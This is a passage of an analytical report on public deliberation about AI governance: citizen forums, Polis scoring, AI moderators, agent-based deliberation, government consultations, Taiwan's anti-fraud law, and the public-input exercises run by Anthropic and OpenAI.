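The law has also changed since the deliberation. The law firm ZwillGen reports in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) that the original Act never took effect and that the governor signed a substantial revision on 14 May 2026. Another law firm, Davis Polk, says the new version drops compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. It is due to take effect in January 2027 if the state finishes the rules in time. Participants' views on the dropped duties may still help other states, but they should not be read as judgements of Colorado's current law.

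### The forum on AI agents

In November 2025, the same Stanford lab ran a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The lab worked with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some of them also served as experts during the event.

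According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture, but wanted agents to ask about their customs instead of guessing from their location or language.

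These findings are specific enough to guide a designer, who could, for example, have an agent prepare a bank transfer and wait for the user to confirm it. But neither summary gives percentages or compares participants with controls, so readers can't tell whether a preference had 55% or 90% support, or whether the discussion changed that support.

### What the AI glasses forum measured

The fullest published figures come from another forum that Meta and the Stanford lab held that month on AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how 319 people in the United States rated each proposal from 0 to 10.

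| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses should process and capture only under the wearer's control | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% | +0.65 |
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules for glasses | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% | +1.30 |
| People should decide for themselves how to use glasses in public | 59.2% | 67.9% | 10.7% | 1.7% | +0.30 |
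| There should be no rules for glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% | −1.04 |

All these changes in average rating are statistically significant except the +0.30. Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by almost 9 points, but the average rating hardly moved. Among people with an opinion, support rose from 66% to 69%, so most of the overall increase seems to have come from people who had no opinion at first. It would be misleading to report this increase as evidence that deliberation persuaded people to favor personal choice.

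The forum had a control group that answered both surveys, but the published comparison with participants covers only the answers before the event. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education and type of area, and their ratings differed significantly on only two proposals, which is good evidence that they started out alike. The comparison doesn't show how the controls' ratings changed, so the figures in the table are changes over time, not estimates of the effect of deliberation.

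### Voting on other people's statements with Polis

In a Deliberative Poll, participants can't change the proposals in the survey. Polis, an open-source program, lets participants write the statements they vote on. Each participant sees short statements from others and votes to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which prevents long arguments between a few people. The software then sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted.

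To find statements that appeal across those groups, Polis calculates a figure for each group and multiplies the results:

score = product over all groups of (agree + 1)/(votes + 2)

Here "agree" is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement, and "votes" is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group voted, and she agreed, the group's figure is 2/3 instead of 1.

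Suppose there are two opinion groups, one of 100 people and one of 20, and everybody votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish every safety test | 95 | 4 | 99 of 120 (83%) | 96/102 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| Companies should publish safety tests after fixing any dangerous flaw | 75 | 15 | 90 of 120 (75%) | 76/102 × 16/22 = 0.54 |

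An ordinary vote would rank the unconditional statement first, but Polis ranks the other one higher because most people in both groups can accept it. This helps organisers who want to find a compromise and stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

The method gives small groups a lot of power. In this example, the 20 people affect the score as much as the other 100, even if few people in the wider population share their opinion. Vague statements such as "AI should be safe" also score well, because almost everyone agrees with them. Scores from different discussions aren't comparable. A statement with about 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.51 with three.

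A high Polis score therefore identifies a statement worth discussing further. It doesn't measure public support unless the participants resemble the public, and many Polis discussions are open to anyone.

### Global Dialogues

A national panel reveals little about how people in other countries want AI to develop. The Collective Intelligence Project started Global Dialogues to regularly collect views from many countries. It recruits people through Prolific, a service that supplies paid participants for online studies, and brings them together on Remesh, a platform for large group conversations.

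Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Some questions recur in every round so researchers can track changes over time. Others come from partners such as AI companies, governments and non-profits. Participants choose from lists, answer in their own words, and vote on one another's ideas.

The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project stresses that the round was not a nationally representative poll. It had an average of only 16 people per country, all of them willing and able to join an online study. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how common this view is in a country such as Kenya or Brazil.

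Global Dialogues can also help organisers prepare longer deliberations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round, developed with the organisers of the forum on AI agents, that asked how far people would trust an agent and what they would give up in return. A quick round across many countries can reveal concerns that the briefing for a longer event should cover. But it gives participants little time to hear from experts or reconsider their views, so it is closer to an interactive survey than to the four days in Lausanne.

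### AI moderators and AI-written summaries

Panels are expensive partly because each small group needs a moderator. The Stanford forums on agents and glasses used an automated moderator. Software on the video platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, steps in when someone is uncivil, moves the group through the agenda, and helps it write questions for the experts.

In the glasses forum, more than 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Human moderators can influence a group too, and without a comparison nobody can say which are worse. But the software moderates every group the same way, so if it tends to cut off emotional speakers, it could shift the result of the whole event. A human moderator who did this would affect only her own group.

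*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that the evidence that moderated discussion reduces polarisation comes from face-to-face meetings. Online groups with an automated moderator may have similar effects, but researchers need to test this separately. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German survey suggests that announcing an AI moderator could put off people who distrust AI.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, distinguish between tools that help people deliberate and tools that do it for them. They make this distinction because they think a panel should leave its members better at reasoning and working together, as well as produce recommendations. They approve of live translation, and of private prompts that help inexperienced moderators improve. They are wary of software that enforces rigid speaking times, because someone describing a painful experience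 may need longer than someone reading out a list. A government that wants a quick answer may care less about improving members' skills, but it would still have reason to worry if members no longer recognised the conclusions as their own.

A language model can condense hours of discussion into a page of themes within minutes, but it may drop an objection that only one person raised or make a disagreement sound milder than it was. Practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that giving a group such a summary puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. The suggested remedy is to have a moderator check the summary and let the group revise it. The Swiss assembly used no AI, and its 40 members approved the wording line by line, but this would be much harder with thousands of participants.

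AI can also help people understand the views behind a decision they dislike. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues built an AI interviewer for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) that talked with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their opinions on work policies. A second tool mapped the interviewees by their predicted support for a proposal and let users listen to clips of their experiences.

In a randomised experiment, 181 people all saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the map found the process more legitimate and understood other people's views better. They did not become consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed, partly because the map sometimes made divisions more obvious. The result is encouraging for organisers who need people to accept decisions they disagree with. But people can see a process as fairer even when it isn't, so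 organisers should also check whether the predicted positions are accurate.

### Agents that deliberate for people

A more radical proposal is to let AI agents do the discussing. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent interviews a person and then represents them in a debate with other agents. Another agent drafts a policy and revises it as the debate goes on. People could contribute to many more decisions this way. Their agents could also discuss information that a company or government would never show to the public.

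The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, first tested the system on simulated people. They had a language model write life stories for imaginary Americans, and ran 1,000 debates among them about how to govern large groups of AI agents. Every debate ended at the earliest opportunity because the simulated people already agreed. Real people seldom agree so easily on policy, so a simulated panel's conclusions should not be treated as a forecast of what a real panel would decide. The researchers do not claim that they are.

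To create real conflict, they then made the agents divide a budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

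Across 5,947 debates, simulated people got closer to the budget they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference. A person who knows how to instruct an agent, or can choose a better model, could therefore gain influence without having a better argument. Organisers could limit this by giving every agent the same model and a fixed word limit, though the researchers have not yet tested these measures.

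In a further experiment, 746 real people tried three ways of dividing a budget and rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person debates with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent represents the person in the debate | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and in the direct comparison in the table, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. None of the three processes included a discussion with other people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine such a discussion, participants split evenly between it and being represented by an agent.

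Someone who sends an AI agent to debate for her also misses much of what might change her mind. Participants adjusted their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after debating directly, and by 13.9 after an agent debated for them. The difference is small, but the people who debated directly talked only with AI agents. It could be larger if they had joined a real panel, where a member might meet someone who has lost a job to AI. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

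### Framing by organisers

Organisers can shape a result through the questions they leave out. The organisers of the forum on AI agents asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which assumes that people will use them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that it would seek feedback on questions the AI industry was already considering. Participants in the glasses forum could give their views on proposals about who should set the rules and how much the glasses should capture, but none of those proposals was a ban.

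Meta's role in that forum deserves particular attention because the company sells AI glasses. In each of ten national samples from forums that Meta took part in between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits, and they may also have been responding to briefings that dwelt on what AI could do for them. Publishing the control groups' results would at least show whether opinion was improving anyway.

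Some of the glasses results, however, were unfavourable to Meta, the sponsor. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture rose from 55% to 73%, and support for having no rules in public fell.

Checking the briefing for balance is a partial remedy, because a committee can make sure that each proposal has good arguments on both sides and still not notice that a proposal has been left out. Organisers could reserve part of the agenda for participants' ideas, as the Swiss assembly and Polis do. They could also give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and publish the results for each version.

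### The influence of experts

Participants depend on experts most for facts they can't check. In the glasses forum, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. People learned the vocabulary much better than they learned how the technology works, so a confident expert could have misled them about how it works.

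Hearing experts who disagree helps a panel when the dispute is about values or the interpretation of evidence. It helps less if all the experts share a false assumption, or if none of them has seen the relevant data because a company holds it. Independent evaluators would be useful witnesses here, since they can tell a panel what they tested and what the company kept from them.

Organisers should also publish how they chose the experts and let members request others. In the forum on AI agents, some of the people who had checked the briefing later answered questions about it. They knew the material well but were perhaps not the most likely to point out its faults.

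### Group pressure

People may change their answers because they heard a good argument or because they don't want to disagree with the group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinion change after deliberation is related to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. The relationship depends on how researchers define a good argument, so it doesn't rule out social pressure.

Deliberative Polls reduce the pressure to conform by asking each person to fill in a survey instead of asking the group to agree on a position. Members of an assembly that writes joint proposals face more of this pressure. The Swiss members rated the respect in their discussions at 10.1 out of 11, which suggests that nobody bullied them, but people can also give way to a friendly group.

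Even if pressure doesn't push everyone in the same direction, it makes the result less certain. Suppose 200 people deliberate in groups of ten, and a tenth of the variation in their final answers is between groups. The usual correction is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The 200 answers then contain about as much information as 105 independent ones (200/1.9). Organisers can check for this problem by assigning people to groups at random and comparing the groups' final views.

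### How long the changes last

If participants return to their old opinions within weeks, their answers at the end of an event may reflect the mood at the time. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues examined whether the effects last, using a national experiment called America in One Room. More than 500 randomly selected registered voters met for a weekend to discuss five major issues. The researchers surveyed them and a control group soon afterwards and again about a year later, and found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote.

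This is good evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects, but a voting intention differs from an opinion on a particular policy. The event was also held in person and concerned familiar political issues. Opinions about AI agents may be less stable, because many participants have little experience with agents and the products change quickly. A follow-up survey a year later would have to distinguish people who forgot the discussion from those who changed their minds after using an agent.

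An opinion can be useful even if it later changes. If a regulator wants to know what informed people think of a rule it will adopt next month, a recent result may be enough. For a law meant to last ten years, it would be wiser to ask the same people again later and convene a new panel when the technology has changed.

### Questions for a panel and questions for a test

Half the respondents in the Swiss survey doubted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates. This result is useful for understanding public opinion, but it is poor evidence about future employment. The table separates factual questions, such as how AI will affect employment, from the judgements about acceptable risk that a panel can make.

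| Subject | What needs measurement | What a panel can judge |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that pays bills | How often it pays the wrong amount | How many errors are acceptable for the convenience, and who should bear the loss |
| AI glasses | How often they record bystanders by mistake | Whether wearers need a bystander's consent |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Whether equally qualified groups get different scores | How large a difference is tolerable, and when applicants deserve a human review |
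| Job losses | How many jobs AI replaces, and what a levy would do to prices | Who should pay to retrain the workers |

Many practical questions combine a value judgement with a factual assumption. Participants in the forum on AI agents were more willing to let an agent handle money if it asked for approval first. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, but it assumes that people notice mistakes when an agent asks them to approve something. Evaluators can test this assumption by slipping wrong payments into a realistic series of requests and counting how many of them users approve.

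The panel's condition would protect users if they caught nearly all the errors. But if they approved most of the wrong payments without reading them, a company could meet the condition and still leave its customers unprotected. The organisers should then take the result back to the panel, whose members might want a spending limit or a delay before large payments, or might decide that agents should not handle money at all.

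## How public input reaches governments and companies

Members of the public can advise on AI, but ministers, legislators and company staff make nearly all the decisions. Whether the advice has any effect depends partly on who asked for it, who receives it and whether anyone has to reply.

| Route | Who asks | Who receives the input | Is a reply owed? | Where it tends to stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
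| Open consultation | A ministry or agency | The same body | Sometimes, by law | Few people hear of it, and officials don't explain what they changed |
| Commissioned panel | A government or the European Commission | Whoever commissioned it | Usually only by promise or custom | The advice is too broad, or comes after the main decision |
| Company exercise | The company, often with a university or non-profit | Its research, policy or product staff | No | Internal review |
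| International campaign | Non-profits and universities | Governments meeting at the United Nations | No | No government has agreed to act on the advice |

### Three open consultations

In an open consultation, a government publishes questions or a draft policy and anyone may comment. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
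|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A national roadmap for AI | Models with downloadable weights |
| Open for comments | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Comments | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (74%) |
| What officials published | A report linking comments to actions, five months later | The final roadmap, six days later | A report with few details of the comments, four months later |

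About one in 50,000 Australians and one in a million Americans commented. Low numbers matter less in a consultation than in a vote, because one comment that finds a mistake in a draft can be more useful than 1,000 that praise it. But the people who could find the mistake have to know that the consultation exists. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) publicised its call mainly through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks, then asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before comments opened and didn't attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find.

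Australia tried harder, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables. During the consultation, an official inquiry published its report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used an algorithm to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians keener to comment on AI.

Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and worked the relevant ones into the roadmap. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes. The head of the NTIA said the agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't specify them. American agencies generally have to answer significant comments when they write binding rules, but this requirement didn't apply to the NTIA because it was only preparing a report.

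Aaronson and Moreno rated the three governments on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. They concluded that all three had informed, consulted and acknowledged people, but that none had been "responsive". This seems harsh on Australia, whose officials named particular submissions and explained how the comments had led them to set up a temporary expert advisory group. That is a modest result, and the government might have created the group anyway, but the government's report at least shows which comments officials claim to have acted on.

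### The European panel's 23 recommendations

The European Commission also convenes panels of randomly selected people. According to its *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, a panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states finished three months of work on 22 November 2026. They gave 23 recommendations on strengthening democratic life to Henna Virkkunen, one of the Commission's executive vice-presidents. AI was one of about a dozen topics, along with social media, citizenship education and preparation for crises. The Commission hired Missions Publiques and a German partner, Ifok, to design and run the sessions, according to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*.

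The Commission chose the subject, paid for the panel and received the results. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that the recommendations will inform the Commission's work on democratic resilience and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative the Commission presented in November 2025. The panel met too late to affect the original plan, but it can still affect how the Commission carries out or extends the Shield. The Commission has promised to consider the recommendations but can reject all of them.

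The new panel's members might get a reply like the one an earlier panel received. In May 2025, that panel of 150 people made 23 recommendations on the EU's next long-term budget. *23 recommendations on the EU budget* (2025) says that the Commission attached them to its budget proposal as an annex. In February 2026, the Commission held a feedback event to tell members how the proposal reflected their work and to hear their reactions. If it takes as long this time, the new panel will hear back in about August 2027.

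The budget panel had better timing, because it finished two months before the Commission was due to make its formal proposal. But the Commission was responsible only for its own draft. The budget must be approved by all the member states and a majority of the European Parliament, neither of which had commissioned the panel. Some recommendations were also very broad. One called for EU sovereignty in digital technologies, and almost any spending on European computing could count as following it.

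### What Taiwan's anti-fraud law owed to a deliberation

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, claims a much more direct effect for a deliberation on AI. On 23 March 2024, while Tang was minister, the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online Deliberative Poll on how large platforms should use AI to protect information integrity, roughly the accuracy and trustworthiness of what people see online. Tang has described what followed as "From broad listening to law in two months". By Tang's account, the ministry consulted technology companies in April, and Taiwan amended its electronic signatures law in May and passed an anti-fraud act in July. Tang has also said that "We translated those ideas into law", and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within a year of the anti-fraud act taking effect. A fall that large would be a good argument for the act, but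 it wouldn't show that the act came from the deliberation.

Part of the claim cannot be true, because the Cabinet approved the amendments on electronic signatures on 29 February, as Focus Taiwan (2024) reported that day, more than three weeks before the deliberation. The legislature passed them on 30 April, according to Focus Taiwan's *Amended act renders electronic signatures legally equal to physical ones* (2024). The deliberation might have helped them pass, but its four topics did not include the legal standing of electronic signatures.

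The anti-fraud law is a better candidate, because the Cabinet approved it on 9 May, almost seven weeks after the event. The package required large platforms to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content or face heavy fines and even suspension (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). Participants had supported substantial fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity. But fraud had been a priority for the government and parliament since 2022 (Yu, *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, 2024), and in April 2023 there was a call for the ministry to make Google, Meta and others remove scam advertisements within a set period (Taipei Times, 2023). Taiwan would very probably have passed an anti-fraud law without the deliberation.

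The rules on advertisers' identities are harder to trace to public input. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* describes regulations, proposed under the act after September 2024, that require platforms to verify who is advertising. None of the proposals in the ministry's published results mentions advertisers. Participants may have raised the subject in their small groups, but Tang had a similar plan before the ministry met the companies. In March 2024, Tang said in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that the government would soon regulate advertising on Facebook, Google and TikTok, and linked this to digital signatures that prove a real person is behind a message.

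The Ministry of Digital Affairs overstates how well its citizens' assembly represented the public. It sent 200,000 text messages and got 1,760 valid responses (under 1%), and 447 people attended. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that it tried to match the share of workers who need a computer or the internet in their jobs, which was 53.6%, but the share among participants was 92.7%. Only 11.7% of participants had no college education. The ministry weighted the answers by age, sex and region, which doesn't correct for either imbalance.

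### Testing influence on one recommendation

An investigator can check whether a panel changed a policy by taking one recommendation and looking for a later decision that matches it. The decision must have a date and come from a body with the power to make it. A close match on an unusual detail is much better evidence than a match on a popular general aim. The investigator must then consider whether the decision would have been the same without the panel, using evidence such as earlier drafts, ministers' previous speeches and demands from other groups.

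In Taiwan, 88.4% of participants in a deliberation agreed by the end that platforms should detect and label posts containing AI-generated material. The closest match to this proposal is a clause in the anti-fraud draft of 9 May that, according to the ministry, would require advertisements to disclose any personal images made with deepfake technology or AI. The draft came after the deliberation, but the clause is narrower than what participants supported because it covers only images of people in advertisements rather than posts in general.

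The clause also had other likely causes. Support for labelling was already 92.8% before the deliberation, so an ordinary survey would have given ministers the same encouragement. Scams that impersonate celebrities had an obvious link to deepfakes. The ministry describes the clause as "in line with public expectations", which is a weaker claim than Tang's. The deliberation probably gave public backing to a measure the government had several reasons to want. An earlier draft of the bill without the clause, or minutes in which officials cited the deliberation as their reason for adding it, would support the stronger conclusion that the deliberation led to the clause.

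Support for forcing platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83.1% to 55.6%, by far the largest drop in the ministry's list. This result would have made a better test, because if the ministry had planned such a rule and then dropped it, that would have been good evidence that officials had listened to something they could not have learned from an opinion poll. Nothing in the ministry's account suggests that this happened.

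On 17 April the ministry also presented the results to international technology companies, which expressed "a positive attitude" towards submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. This fits participants' request that the centre test models for information integrity, but it doesn't mean that the companies have submitted any models.

Counting adopted recommendations can exaggerate a panel's influence. Suppose a government adopts 10 of a panel's 20 recommendations, but also adopts 8 of 20 similar proposals that no panel had considered. The panel probably changed only about 2 decisions, assuming both sets were equally likely to be adopted without a panel. The count can also understate a panel's influence, because it may miss cases where the panel persuaded officials to abandon a bad plan.

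### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies don't need a legislature's approval to change their models, so they can act on public input faster than a government. Anthropic tried using public input in 2023 with Constitutional AI, its method of training a model on a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and Anthropic then trains it on the results. Anthropic's staff had written the original list of principles.

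Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample roughly matched American adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used the Polis software to vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and turned those with broad support into a list of principles. About half of the ideas on this list overlapped with Anthropic's own.

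The team trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious questions, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse. The experiment showed that a developer can use the votes of ordinary people to train a working model with no obvious loss of ability.

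The public's model was a research model and never became the standard Claude, but one of its principles did reach the product. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic credits the project as the source of a new principle on respect for the rights of disabled people. This is clearer evidence of influence than anything in Taiwan, because Anthropic named the source, the change and the model. Still, it was only one principle out of dozens, and Anthropic's staff chose it.

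### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 exercise started from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which its products already followed. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged answers on subjects where people's values differ. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, each with four possible answers. They ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

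To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its reasoning models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If this means that they put two answers in the same order, chance agreement would be 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than what the Spec says. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

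OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, for example that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read a million people's responses this way.

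OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting the rest aside "based on principle or feasibility". It distinguished clarifications of what the Spec already meant from changes to its principles, and said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec.

OpenAI was cautious because people had judged each answer separately. Someone who sees no harm in one piece of tailored political writing may not have considered the effect of a model producing a million of them. OpenAI raised a similar concern about erotica, where participants had not been asked to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence. These are sensible objections to treating the rankings as instructions, but they are also a reason to run a longer deliberation in which people hear about the wider risks, since OpenAI's staff alone currently decide how much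 those risks should count.

OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant, which would have been an easy and useful check. It did publish the data, so outsiders can look for preferences that the proposals missed. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment, among other ways of gathering public feedback.

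### The sponsors of the AI-agents forum

The six companies that worked with Stanford on the November 2025 forum about AI agents got fairly specific advice, including that an agent should ask for approval before it completes a risky action. There appears to be no public record of any of them changing a product because of this advice, though some may have done so privately. Many developers would build an approval step anyway, to avoid complaints and lawsuits, so finding one in a product would be weak evidence of the forum's influence unless the company explained its decision.

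Meta had been similarly vague about an earlier forum on chatbots, which involved more than 1,500 people in four countries. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote for the company that its teams "have been reviewing these findings as they can help plan for future work." The findings included support for letting chatbots use past conversations and seem human, as long as people know about it. A company that already wanted to build such features could follow this advice without being influenced by the public, so a better test of public influence is how a sponsor responds to advice that would cost it money.

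In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025), who helps lead the Stanford lab, announced the agents forum as a way to give companies direct insight into what users want. She also conceded that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants companies to make public input part of product development, and governments to give them reasons to do it.

### A citizens' track and an assembly on the pace of AI

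Routes for public input into international bodies are less developed than those into governments or companies. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Missions Publiques and groups in India, Uganda and Latin America, and the non-profit Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum where governments discuss AI. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

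Nobody has to reply to the campaign, and the Global Dialogue cannot make binding rules. The campaign's supporters could win a regular slot on the agenda without affecting any government's policy. A more useful first concession would be a promise from a few governments to answer the assemblies' conclusions in writing before the next meeting.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore, writing with Tang, makes a far more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that AI companies and governments can't slow down because none of them trusts the others to do the same. They compare the problem to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag but will settle for the hare if he expects the others to leave.

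Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 10p from slowing down, so it should slow down if p is above 0.6. A company convinced that its rival will probably keep its word therefore has reason to slow down without being forced.

Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification. But a company has little reason to trust evaluators who were brought in by a rival and apply that rival's risk thresholds, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

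The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, a company would do better by racing no matter what it expected the rival to do, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is true for anyone who thinks the danger is large, but some decision-makers in Washington and Beijing may not think it is.

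Governments might also not find such an assembly credible. A lottery that gave everyone in the world an equal chance would put about 170 people from China and 40 from the United States in an assembly of 1,000. American officials might object to those numbers, and Chinese officials might object to citizens speaking without the state's approval. The assembly also could not inspect a data centre itself, so it would depend on evaluators for the facts it needed to judge how much risk to accept.

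### Legitimacy without power

Critics of public participation object that it can make a decision look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. A company that has already settled on a product can hold a forum, publish the favourable results and tell legislators that it has listened to the public. A ministry can do the same with a bill. The sponsor benefits whether or not the public's input changes anything, and the participants have given up their time.

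The examples above don't prove that any sponsor acted in bad faith, but several are consistent with it. The Colombian roadmap came out six days after comments closed. Tang credited a deliberation with a law whose draft the Cabinet had already approved. OpenAI says one of its goals is to make the way it shapes its models more legitimate, and admits that a process with many automated parts may not make it legitimate enough. People seem to have noticed the general problem. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people across its member countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

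One remedy is for the sponsor to say in advance what it will do with the results. It could promise to adopt any proposal with 80% support, or more modestly to put each one to a vote of its board or parliament by a certain date. Such promises are hard to enforce. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on the climate "without filter". He later rejected three of them outright, and his government weakened others. Still, the promise gave the convention's members and reporters a specific commitment to judge him against.

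A published response is less demanding for a sponsor and easier to check. For each recommendation, the sponsor can state whether it accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, who will carry it out and by when, and whether it had already planned to do so. Sponsors rarely state the last item, but it would save outsiders much of the investigation that the Taiwanese case requires. Australia's report and the Commission's feedback event each provided some of this information.

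If an independent host, such as a university or a public body, chooses a panel's questions, experts and publication date, the sponsor can't limit the agenda to subjects that suit it. But the host needs funding, and independence can reduce the panel's influence, since officials listen more to advice they asked for. A reasonable compromise is for the sponsor to fund the panel and promise a reply, while the host controls the rest of the process.

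Unlike a panel that dissolves after its last session, a standing body can follow up on earlier recommendations. Since 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council, chosen by lot, that picks subjects for larger panels. The parliament must discuss a panel's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a permanent UK assembly on AI and society, which came from an event with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the public. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The EU's panels are already "a fixed part" of the Commission's activities, according to EPTA's *Citizens' Panel on Preparedness*,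 although each panel has new members and the Commission sets its subject.

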